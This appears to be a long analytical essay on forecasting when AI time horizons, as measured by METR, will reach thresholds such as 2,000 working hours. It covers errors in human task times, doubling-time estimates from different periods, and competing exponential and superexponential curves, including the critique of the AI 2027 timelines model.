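METR's update of 20 November 2026 introduced a new suite, Time Horizon 2 (TH2), which addresses saturation by adding harder tasks. According to Newsroom America, the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Separately from the horizon, METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment and colleagues say in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so the longer suite has not solved the measurement problem.

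The latest frontier value is still the second-hand figure of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. Faisal gives no exact number of hours or confidence interval, so it is best to treat 40 hours as a round figure with a wide margin of error.

Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, probably because of cost. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to make one. The longer tasks let METR bound the best models' horizons again. But the horizon now depends more on judgements about how long work would take, and the bootstrap, at least as METR ran it on the earlier suite, does not cover errors in those judgements.

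METR measured the size of such errors by comparing different people's times on the same tasks, and by comparing researchers' estimates with actual times where it had both. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

Errors of this size probably inflate the measured horizon. In any list of noisy measurements, the largest values are disproportionately ones that came out too high, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their labels, and an agent that passes them looks more capable than it is. METR tested this in two ways. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. METR also added artificial noise to the human times, recorded how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction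 of 36%, though METR warns against taking that figure literally. Its overall guess is a reduction of about 30% for frontier models, and it cannot rule out anything between zero and 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found a correction in the other direction. METR discards failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. Suppose three people try a task, one finishes in four hours, and the others give up after ten. METR's rule makes it a four-hour task, though the typical person would need longer. Including failed attempts lengthens the estimated task times and raises AI models' horizons by 28–47%.

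ErnestScribbler also propagated the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The change is modest because independent errors on many tasks partly average out, but an error shared across tasks would not. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical spread between people, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler was testing the effect of such an error and does not claim that METR has made one. But TH2 makes a shared error more likely, since a few researchers who misjudge month-long projects would probably misjudge most of them in the same direction.

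The corrections for noise and for failed attempts come from different methods, and nobody has applied both to the same data. If they are roughly independent, they nearly cancel. Lowering a horizon by 30% and then raising it by 28–47% leaves it between 10% below and 3% above its original value. This gives no strong reason to move the central estimate away from 40 hours, but good reason to put a wider range around it than METR's method would give.

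### Estimating a horizon from a capability index

METR does not measure every model, and its results can arrive weeks or months after a release. In August 2026 its page still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without horizons. Forecasters fill such gaps with a general capability index, usually the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has measured, Naam reports, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The conversion is

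horizon of new model = horizon of known model × 2^(difference in index points / 5)

A model that scores ten points above one with an 80% horizon of four hours would thus have a horizon of 16 hours.

The method is quick, but a small error in the conversion rate matters more the further a model is from the last measured one. If a model is 15 points ahead, a rate of five points per doubling implies a horizon eight times as long. A rate of four implies more than thirteen times, and a rate of six implies less than six times. The rate also comes from models whose horizons the old suite could measure, so using it for models beyond that range assumes the same relation holds there, which nobody has checked.

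A general index can also be misleading about a model that is unusually good at software. Marcus makes a similar point about Mythos, whose horizon alarmed many observers even though its score on the Epoch index was close to the existing trend. The conversion also turns steady growth in the index into exponential growth in the horizon, so a series of converted values is not separate evidence that the exponential trend is continuing.

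Even so, the method gives a plausible answer for late 2026. Naam compares index-based 80% horizons with OpenAI's records of its staff's tasks, and his figures imply an index-based 80% horizon of just under nine hours. Dividing a 50% horizon of 40 hours by 5 gives an 80% horizon of eight hours. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours depends on a similar conversion, from Anthropic's internal index. The agreement makes a large error in the press figure for Astra less likely, but it does nothing to rule out an error in METR's human times, because METR's measurements also set the scale for the conversion.

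### From error in the level to error in the date

If the true horizon is the reported one divided by k, the trend has log2(k) more doublings to go before it reaches any given threshold. The crossing date therefore moves by

shift = doubling time × log2(k)

A factor-of-two error in the current horizon moves the arrival date by exactly one doubling time, whatever the threshold. When METR announced the measure in 2025, it said that even a tenfold error would change the arrival date by only about two years, based on a doubling time of seven months. Faster growth reduces the effect, so at 3.6 months per doubling the same error would change the date by only about a year.

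| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using values from before the March 2026 fix | True value up to 20% lower | 1 month later | 2 months later |
| A different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | 2 months later | 4 months later |
| Noise in human times (METR's guess) | About 30% lower | 2 months later | 4 months later |
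| Ignoring failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1–2 months earlier | 2–4 months earlier |
| Shared error in human times | Factor of 2.3 either way | 4 months either way | 8 months either way |

A forecaster can combine these errors into a single distribution around 40 hours, measured in doublings. No published interval for Astra is at hand, but the one for Opus 4.6 can be used instead, and its width corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. A shared error of a factor of 2.3 seems unlikely, and treating it as two standard deviations out gives that error a standard deviation of about 0.6 doublings. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.1 doublings, or a range of about 19 to 86 hours for one standard deviation either way.

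Error in the starting point matters most when the forecaster is sure of the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 167 hours and a seven-month doubling time, allowing for this error raises the probability of a crossing by the end of 2027 from zero to 45%. It makes little difference with the spread of thresholds from the previous section, which has a standard deviation of 2.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the probability of having passed the true threshold goes from 29% to 31% for the end of 2027, and from 81% to 79% for the end of 2028. Most forecasters would therefore gain more from thinking harder about the threshold than from a better measurement of Astra's horizon.

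That calculation treats the level and the doubling time as separate inputs, which is valid only for errors that affect all models alike. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because lengthening every task by the same factor raises all the horizons together. Saturation and noise in the longest tasks affect some models more than others. In METR's test, noise in human times had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. An error that inflates only the newest models' horizons also makes recent growth look too fast. If the frontier appears to have doubled three times over some period but the last value is twice what it should be, it doubled only twice, and the true doubling time is 50% longer. A forecaster who lowers the current horizon for this reason should also lengthen the doubling time.

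## Estimating the doubling time

Going from a 40-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, so every month added to the doubling time delays the 2,000-hour horizon by 5.6 months. METR's published estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 207 days. They differ mainly because they use data from different years, so a forecaster has to decide which years best predict the next few.

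### Fitting the line

Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by ordinary least squares. In base 2 it is

log2(horizon) = a + b × release date

The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. A slope of 1.76 doublings a year gives a doubling time of 0.57 years, or 207 days.

Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. If x is a model's release date, y is its log2 horizon, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the slope is

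b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Models released far from the average date have the most influence on the slope. GPT-2, from February 2019, is the most extreme case. A line from GPT-2 to o3, from April 2025, gives 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or 193 days each. The regression gives 207 days because it also uses the models in between, and o3 lies above the fitted line.

GPT-2's horizon is hard to measure because even the shortest tasks in the suite take a person about a second. METR considers this unimportant because the slope is similar whether the true value is half a second or three seconds. But those values are 2.6 doublings apart, and a line through only the first and last points would give a doubling time of 165 days with half a second and 203 days with three seconds. The difference has less effect on the regression, which uses all the models, and no effect on a fit that starts in 2023,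 which leaves out GPT-2.

The release date is the day the developer first announced the model. A constant delay between building a model and announcing it would not change the slope. But if developers start holding back their best models for longer, the line will understate growth inside the companies.

### Why only record-setters should count

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 frontier models and four near the frontier. A forecast of when the best system will reach a threshold should use a line fitted only to models that had the longest horizon when they came out.

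Suppose that successive frontier models come out four months apart and have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. A line fitted to them gives a doubling time of four months. Now suppose that two small, cheap models with two-hour horizons come out at the same time as the eight-hour one. A line fitted to all six models gives a doubling time of eight months, although the frontier has not slowed. Developers now release many small models, so a fit to every release would reflect the growing popularity of these models as well as the pace of the frontier.

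Keeping only record-setters introduces a smaller bias in the other direction, because a model whose measured horizon was too high by luck is more likely to count as a record. If four equally good models each have an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the best-looking one will seem, on average, half a doubling better than it is. More companies compete at the frontier now than in 2019, so the bias probably makes recent growth look slightly too fast. The effect is limited because much of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which raises or lowers all the models together.

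The forecaster also has to choose where to start the extrapolation. METR extended the long-run line, which has a doubling time of 207 days, and reached 167 hours in 2030. Starting from o3's actual horizon of 110 minutes, with the same doubling time, moves that date to December 2028. This earlier date is right only if the latest model's lead over the line is permanent, whereas METR's extension assumes that the frontier will fall back to the line. Later models' horizons have not fallen back to it, so starting from the latest model is better, provided that its measurement is sound.

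### Estimates from different periods

The table applies each estimate to the 5.6 doublings between 40 and 2,000 hours, counting from 20 November 2026. The estimates from METR's original task suite come from Kwa and colleagues, and those from Time Horizon 1.1 come from METR's January 2026 table. The last row uses the figure in press reports of Kinniment and colleagues' November update.

| Data used | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to 2,000 hours | Crossing date |
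|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4 times | 38 months | January 2030 |
| 2024 models | Original | 143 days | 5.9 times | 27 months | February 2029 |
| Since 2019 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 36 months | November 2029 |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 24 months | November 2028 |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times | 16 months | April 2028 |
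| November 2026 update, as reported | Time Horizon 2 | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times | 20 months | July 2028 |

The crossing dates span 21 months, even though all of them assume the same threshold and current horizon. The dates are slightly late because they count from the day METR published its results. The regression uses release dates, so the count should start on the day the best model came out.

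Some of the differences between rows reflect changes in the tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It did not re-estimate any models from before 2023 on the new suite, so the 196-day figure combines old measurements of those models with new measurements of later ones.

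The January table also predates the March 2026 correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lowering the horizon at the end of a two-year period by the full 20% removes about a third of a doubling from a total of about eight, which lengthens the estimated doubling time from 89 days to about 93. This change is small compared with the differences between periods.

### METR's sensitivity analysis

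Kwa and colleagues tested how much their estimated date for a 167-hour horizon depended on details of the method by applying 10,000 random perturbations to the data for each source of error. They report that the fit is not sensitive to the regularization penalty, to how they weighted the tasks, or to whether the regression gave some models more weight than others. METR later noted that adding independent random noise to the human task times also had minimal impact.

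The choice of period matters much more. Reaching 167 hours from o3's horizon of 110 minutes takes 6.5 doublings. If the doubling time is 143 days, as the same researchers found for 2024 models, rather than 207, the crossing comes 14 months earlier. With the 89 days from the later suite, it comes 25 months earlier. The 95% confidence interval around 207 days, from 166 to 240, gives a range of only 16 months in the crossing date.

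A forecaster who reads that the trend is robust should therefore check what the researchers tested. METR's analysis gives good reason to believe that the horizon doubled about every seven months, on average, between 2019 and 2025. Whether to extrapolate that average depends on whether growth has sped up.

### Has growth sped up since 2024?

The horizons that Lee lists for successive leading models suggest a clear change around the end of 2024.

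| Step | Horizon | Time between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 months | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 months | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 to 12 hours | 6 months | 3.0 months |

Kwa and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2025. When they excluded the very short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than over the whole period. o3 was also further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and this held when they scored tasks on a continuous scale instead of as pass or fail.

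The last step in the table is weak evidence by itself, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. If GPT-5's horizon is held at three hours, the lower end of that interval implies a doubling time of eight months, and the upper end implies about six weeks. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact. The step from o1 to GPT-5 is better evidence, because both models' horizons were well within the range the suite could measure.

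### Does the scale itself create the speed-up?

A bend in the measuring scale could make steady progress look like acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve, which is nearly flat between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, provides a way to check. A fit that begins in 2023 or 2024 starts with models whose horizons are in this range, so part of the growth it measures might have required little improvement in the models.

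Their method treats each task as having a hidden difficulty and each AI as having a hidden ability, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. They estimate a task's difficulty from the results of all 26 AIs, how long the task takes humans, and the family of similar tasks it belongs to. This calculation does not use release dates, so it cannot build in a trend over time.

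The new curve most changes the horizons of six models from about GPT-4's era. METR had estimated these horizons at 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The first points in a fit that starts in 2023 or 2024 are therefore less certain than they look, which matters because points at either end of the period have the most influence on the fitted slope.

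Even so, the flat stretch is unlikely to explain the speed-up. The frontier took 21 months to go from 4 to 40 minutes, a range that covers most of that stretch, and grew faster after that. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability estimates, after rescaling, matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line method seems to have tracked ability quite closely, even where it got the conversion to human time wrong. If so, the acceleration in METR's series is an acceleration in ability. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth.

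Their result is more troubling for extrapolating to longer tasks. The suite they studied stops at 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will get harder for AI at the same steady rate. Data from shorter tasks can't show how steeply difficulty rises between 100 and 1,000 hours. If it rises little, models will cross that range quickly, as they may have crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes. If it rises steeply, the horizon will grow much more slowly for the same gains in ability.

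### Long tasks without human timings

A systematic error in estimated task times could also distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, a concern that METR's note on the measure's limitations attributes to Tom Cunningham of METR. Most of the longer tasks have estimated times instead of measured ones. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

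An error shared by all tasks would leave the slope alone, but an error that grows with the length of the task would not. Suppose that

labelled time = c × (true time)^γ

The constant c affects only the level of the horizon, but γ stretches the logarithmic scale, so

measured doubling time = true doubling time / γ

If γ is 1.2, a true doubling time of 120 days will appear to be 100 days. A similar distortion may have affected the doubling time of about 70 days that Kwa and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The time estimates in that set assume an engineer who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates understate how long an outside contractor would need, especially on the easier issues. That would stretch the time scale and make growth look too fast.

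METR argues that such errors matter little for the long-run trend, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. They matter more over a short period. Suppose the long tasks in the suite are half as long as labeled, so that the horizon for Opus 4.6 is six hours instead of the measured 12. The trend from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 then loses one of its 14.4 doublings, and its doubling time rises by 7%. The trend from o1 to Opus 4.6 loses one of 4.2, and its doubling time rises by 32%, from 3.4 to 4.4 months.

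Cunningham's point is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 89 days. But if the horizon had kept doubling every 6.3 months after o1, it would have reached about three hours by February 2026, so the measured 12 hours would have to be four times the true value for error to explain the whole speed-up. Three hours is outside METR's confidence interval, and a fourfold error is much larger than the reduction of about 30% that METR suspects from noise in human times. Time Horizon 2 does not settle the question, since most of its human times are also estimates.

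### Evidence from other kinds of task

Other benchmarks help show whether the faster growth is specific to METR's suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and several other domains. In the software and reasoning domains, horizons were between 50 and somewhat over 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were far shorter but growing at similar rates.

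Progress in self-driving was much slower. On data for Tesla's system, METR found about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. At that pace, 5.6 doublings would take more than nine years. This difference need not affect forecasts for an advanced-planning system that works through a computer, but it makes the software doubling time unsuitable for a system that is also expected to act in the physical world.

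METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The comparison supports a recent doubling time of a few months for software and reasoning, but the range of two to six months is too wide to choose between estimates of 89 and 131 days. A forecaster can be fairly confident that the recent doubling time has been shorter than seven months, but much less confident that it has been as short as three.

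The pace may also have changed more than once. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. If the whole frontier has sped up similarly, a single line fitted to all the data since 2024 averages two different rates.

### Why the regression interval is too narrow

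The 95% interval of 166 to 240 days comes from a bootstrap like the one METR uses for single horizons, so it covers only chance variation in the tasks and attempts. It does not account for how the estimate would change with a different choice of years, or for the possibility that the future trend will differ from the past one.

The interval may still describe the average from 2019 to 2025 well, but it was a poor forecast of the pace since o3, which has been about 130 days per doubling.

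Simply switching to a shorter period makes the sampling error larger. If the points scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = σ / √Σ(x − x̄)²

For n models spread evenly over L years, this is approximately

SE(b) ≈ σ × √12 / (L × √n)

A fit to six models over two years therefore has a standard error in the slope about four times as large as a fit to 12 models over six years. As a percentage of the slope, the error increases less, because recent growth has been faster. METR's interval implies a standard error of about 9% for the long-run doubling time, which scales to roughly 17% for a two-year fit with a doubling time of 89 days.

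### Weighting several periods

A forecaster can weight the estimates from different periods by how likely each is to match the future pace of growth. For example, the weights might be 15% for a doubling time of 196 days, 25% for 131 days, 35% for 110 days and 25% for 89 days. The 110-day estimate gets the most weight because it is the newest and comes from a suite with longer tasks, but it gets no more than 35% because it is second-hand.

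It is best to average the logarithms of the doubling times, since an error of a factor of two is equally serious in either direction. This gives a central value of 119 days, or 3.9 months. The uncertainty has two parts:

total variance = average variance within periods + variance between periods

A standard error of 9% for the long-run estimate and 17% for the others gives a variance within periods of about 0.026 on the natural-log scale. The variance between periods is 0.063, so about 70% of the total variance comes from not knowing which period to trust. Together they give a standard deviation of 0.30. If the doubling time is lognormally distributed, its 80% range is 81 to 174 days and its 95% range is 66 to 213 days.

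Starting from a horizon of exactly 40 hours, the central estimate reaches 2,000 hours in September 2028, with an 80% range from February 2028 to July 2029. The horizon reaches 2,000 hours by the end of 2028 if the doubling time is below 137 days, which has a probability of 68% under these weights. Using only METR's interval around 207 days would make that probability practically zero, while using only the 89-day estimate, with its 17% error, would make it about 99%.

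The four estimates rely on overlapping data, because every fit that starts in 2019 or 2023 also includes the models released since 2024. They are therefore not independent, and having four of them does not justify a narrower range.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and the record so far offers only one useful test. In 2025, the full series gave a doubling time of 207 days and the 2024 models gave 143. The doubling time that followed was about 130 days, so the 2024 models gave the better forecast. That supports preferring recent data when the threshold is only two or three doublings away. A threshold of 2,000 hours or more leaves more time for a temporary burst of growth to end, which is a reason to give the long-run estimate more weight. Raising its weight from 15% to 50%, with 20% each for the 131-day and 110-day estimates and 10% for the 89-day estimate, lengthens the central doubling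 time from 119 to 149 days and moves the central crossing date from September 2028 to March 2029.

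## Choosing the shape of the curve

Every crossing date so far is based on a constant doubling time. If that time is 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon reaches 10,000 hours, the equivalent of a one-year task at 80% reliability, in April 2029. The date moves to August 2028 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and to April 2030 if each takes 10% more. Several such curves fit METR's measurements about equally well, so a forecaster has to decide how much probability to give each one.

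### The candidate curves

The exponential curve is the formula used so far, with H₀ for today's horizon, D for the doubling time and t for the months from now:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

This curve reaches every finite threshold eventually, but it never becomes infinite.

Many different curves are superexponential. Forecasters often use one in which each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction α. The next doubling takes D months, the one after it D × (1 − α), and so on. Adding up this geometric series gives the time for n doublings:

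t = D × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

If α is 10%, the term 0.9^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total can never exceed ten times D. With D at 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any date before then:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/D)^(−k), where k = −ln 2 / ln(1 − α)

For an α of 10%, k is about 6.6. The horizon becomes infinite when t equals D/α. H₀ does not affect that date, so a forecaster who started from 40 seconds instead of 40 hours would still get November 2029.

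A hyperbola that becomes infinite after T months is

H(t) = H₀ / (1 − t/T)

A hyperbola is the same curve with k equal to 1, which requires an α of 50%. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so the hyperbola bends upwards far more sharply than the curve with an α of 10%.

A quadratic curve can bend more gently:

log2 H(t) = log2 H₀ + t/D + c × t²

When c is positive, doublings keep getting shorter, but the horizon stays finite at every date.

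A logistic curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling M:

H(t) = M / (1 + (M/H₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/D))

Here D is the doubling time while the horizon is far below the ceiling. The growth rate is the early rate multiplied by (1 − H/M), so growth has slowed by only 20% when the horizon reaches a fifth of the ceiling. A 20% slowdown is hard to detect when the doubling time has a standard error of 17%. The data therefore can't yet rule out a ceiling of 200 hours, which would mean the horizon never reaches a working year of 2,000 hours.

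The next table shows how much α matters, starting from 40 hours on 20 November 2026 with a next doubling of 3.6 months.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Crosses 2,000 hours | Crosses 10,000 hours | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | December 2027 | February 2028 | May 2028 |
| 10% shorter | March 2028 | August 2028 | November 2029 |
| 5% shorter | May 2028 | November 2028 | November 2032 |
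| The same | July 2028 | April 2029 | Never |
| 10% longer | January 2029 | April 2030 | Never |

### The argument from infinite horizons

METR has a theoretical reason to expect an upward bend at some point. If developers build an AI with at least a 50% chance of success on every task a human expert can do, however long, its 50% horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so the horizon would have to outgrow any exponential by the time such an AI arrived. In its note on the measure's limitations, METR calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on how sharply growth will bend.

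The argument depends on defining the horizon by an absolute success rate. An AI could match experts at every task length and still have a finite horizon if experts themselves fail more often on longer tasks, as METR's human data suggest.

Even if the argument is right, the bend may come too late to matter. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until it reaches 1,000 hours, and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon crosses 10,000 hours only about a month earlier than it would on a pure exponential. If the bend starts now, the crossing comes eight months earlier. A bend that starts beyond 10,000 hours does not change the crossing date.

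An early bend needs its own justification, and the usual one is that long tasks differ less from each other than short ones do. The AI Futures Project suggested in 2025 that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step takes roughly six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the suggestion is consistent with an α of 10%.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, doubts it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Titotal argues that an amateur can do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

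Eli Lifland, who built much of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, thinks the case for a bend is much stronger at very long horizons. He thinks going from 100 to 1,000 years is likely to be much easier than going from one day to ten. He is less sure that going from one week to ten weeks is easier than going from one day to ten. The thresholds for an advanced-planning system mostly lie between a month and a few years of work, so his stronger case applies mainly to horizons longer than these.

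### What the measurements can distinguish

In its original analysis, which covered models released up to early 2025, METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits. The exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and the other two fitted poorly. METR chose not to try curves with more parameters because it had only 12 frontier models, and a more flexible curve would probably have fitted the noise in the data.

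This was good evidence against a hyperbola, but much weaker against a gentle bend. Titotal fitted the shrinking-doublings curve to METR's 80% horizons and got an α of 8.4%, with a doubling time of about four and a half months at the start of the forecast. A quadratic fitted about as well, but it gave a horizon of a few months by 2030, while the shrinking-doublings curve gave an infinite one.

A later reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested this more systematically, with data that ran to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing. As in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, each AI has an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. Each task also has a discrimination a, which measures how well it separates strong AIs from weak ones:

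P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b))

A task's expected difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it, but individual tasks can be harder or easier than their length predicts. METR's standard method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In the reanalysis, a sizable share of tasks were as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long.

The reanalysis then fitted four curves for how ability changes with release date. The first is a straight line, which corresponds to an exponentially growing time horizon because difficulty follows the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power-law curve can speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off in an S-shape.

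The reanalysis scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, and the curves' predicted probabilities matched actual success rates almost equally well. When the reanalysis added METR's older models, the largest gap fell to about three points, so the six-point gap is a poor reason to prefer any curve.

The forecasts for the 50% horizon differ much more. The table gives the mean crossing date for each curve, with its 95% credible interval.

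| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

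The quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon ten months before the linear curve does, and a 125-year horizon two and a half years before. The reanalysis acknowledges that its uncertainty intervals are too narrow because it treats the human task times as exactly known.

The reanalysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. The estimated date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power-law fit favoured an upward bend over a downward one. But the saturating curve, which eventually slows, fitted about as well, so that preference comes partly from the choice of formula.

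Adding data from before 2024 does not show which curve shape to choose, because the trend has a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well. A METR researcher commenting on the reanalysis guessed that an exponential or a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period best.

If the curve bends upward, an error in the current level also shifts the forecast date less. The reanalysis calculated the 80% horizon both for a task of average difficulty and for a randomly chosen task of the same length. The horizon for the random task was roughly ten times shorter, because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. Using the shorter horizon delays the date when the horizon reaches one month by 20 months on the linear curve but by only 11 on the quadratic. The tenfold gap is disputed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons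 about twice as long as METR's published ones. He guessed that the reanalysis had treated errors in estimated task times as real differences in difficulty.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

Titotal mainly criticized the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding about 30 times as fast and as cheaply. It gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to superexponential growth. In the superexponential case, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

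With those values, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or threshold. A Reddit user demonstrated this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The first version of the model also fixed α at 10%, with no uncertainty, although few other numbers affected its results as much.

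Titotal also found that the exponential option was not exponential, because the model sped up every curve to account for AI helping with AI research. Run backwards, this adjustment implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the model's authors had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. This objection is stronger than the one about infinity, because a curve that eventually fails can still be a fair approximation over a few years, while the speed-up contradicted an author's own estimate of recent progress.

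The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth and agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical output. They disagreed that a model should leave out important factors for lack of data, and they still considered a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move their median much, but later added that it plausibly would.

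*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to different standards for how closely a model must match past data, and argues that titotal's is sometimes too strict. Forecasters must use judgement where the data run out. But titotal was right that a model built on judgement should show how much its results depend on that judgement. By then, Lifland had released a version that treated α as uncertain and allowed superexponential growth to begin at a later horizon.

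Events since mid-2025 have ruled out some of the steepest curves. Titotal drew six that were defensible on the data available then. Two of them, one with an α of 20% and one with the AI 2027 model's own central values, put the 80% horizon at a month and a half, or about 250 working hours, by mid-2026. In November 2026 the actual horizon was probably about eight hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 250 hours around May 2028, which is between the dates given by titotal's fast exponential (mid-2027) and quadratic (mid-2029).

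### The bend as an adjustable parameter

The AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the post introducing the new one, relates the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by software efficiency, so a company can raise it by buying chips or finding better methods.

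The forecaster first chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need. The model extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute would produce that horizon, then simulates how fast a leading company reaches that amount. Growth slows if the supply of chips or researchers grows more slowly. It speeds up as AI takes over more of the coding, but by less than in the old model, because better software becomes harder to find and experiments still need computing power.

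The doubling difficulty growth factor sets the shape of the curve. It is the growth in effective compute needed for one doubling of the horizon, divided by the growth needed for the previous doubling. A factor of 1 makes the horizon exponential in effective compute, a factor below 1 makes it superexponential, and a factor above 1 makes it grow more slowly than an exponential. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the factor equals 1 − α, so a factor of 0.9 means each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

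According to METR, changing only the factor by which successive doublings shorten or lengthen can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The effect is large because the model's users have often set very high thresholds, such as the 125 years in the reanalysis. Reaching 125 working years at 80% reliability from a 50% horizon of 40 hours takes about 15 doublings. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, all 15 take 28 months when each is 10% shorter than the last, 54 months when all are equal, and more than nine years when each is 10% longer. For a threshold of 2,000 hours, the same three cases take 16, 20 and 26 months.

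The forecast also depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's values, switching to a pure exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. A pure exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030. He preferred a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but he doubted that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of superexponential growth, because other benchmarks had also sped up and there was no theoretical reason for them to go to infinity.

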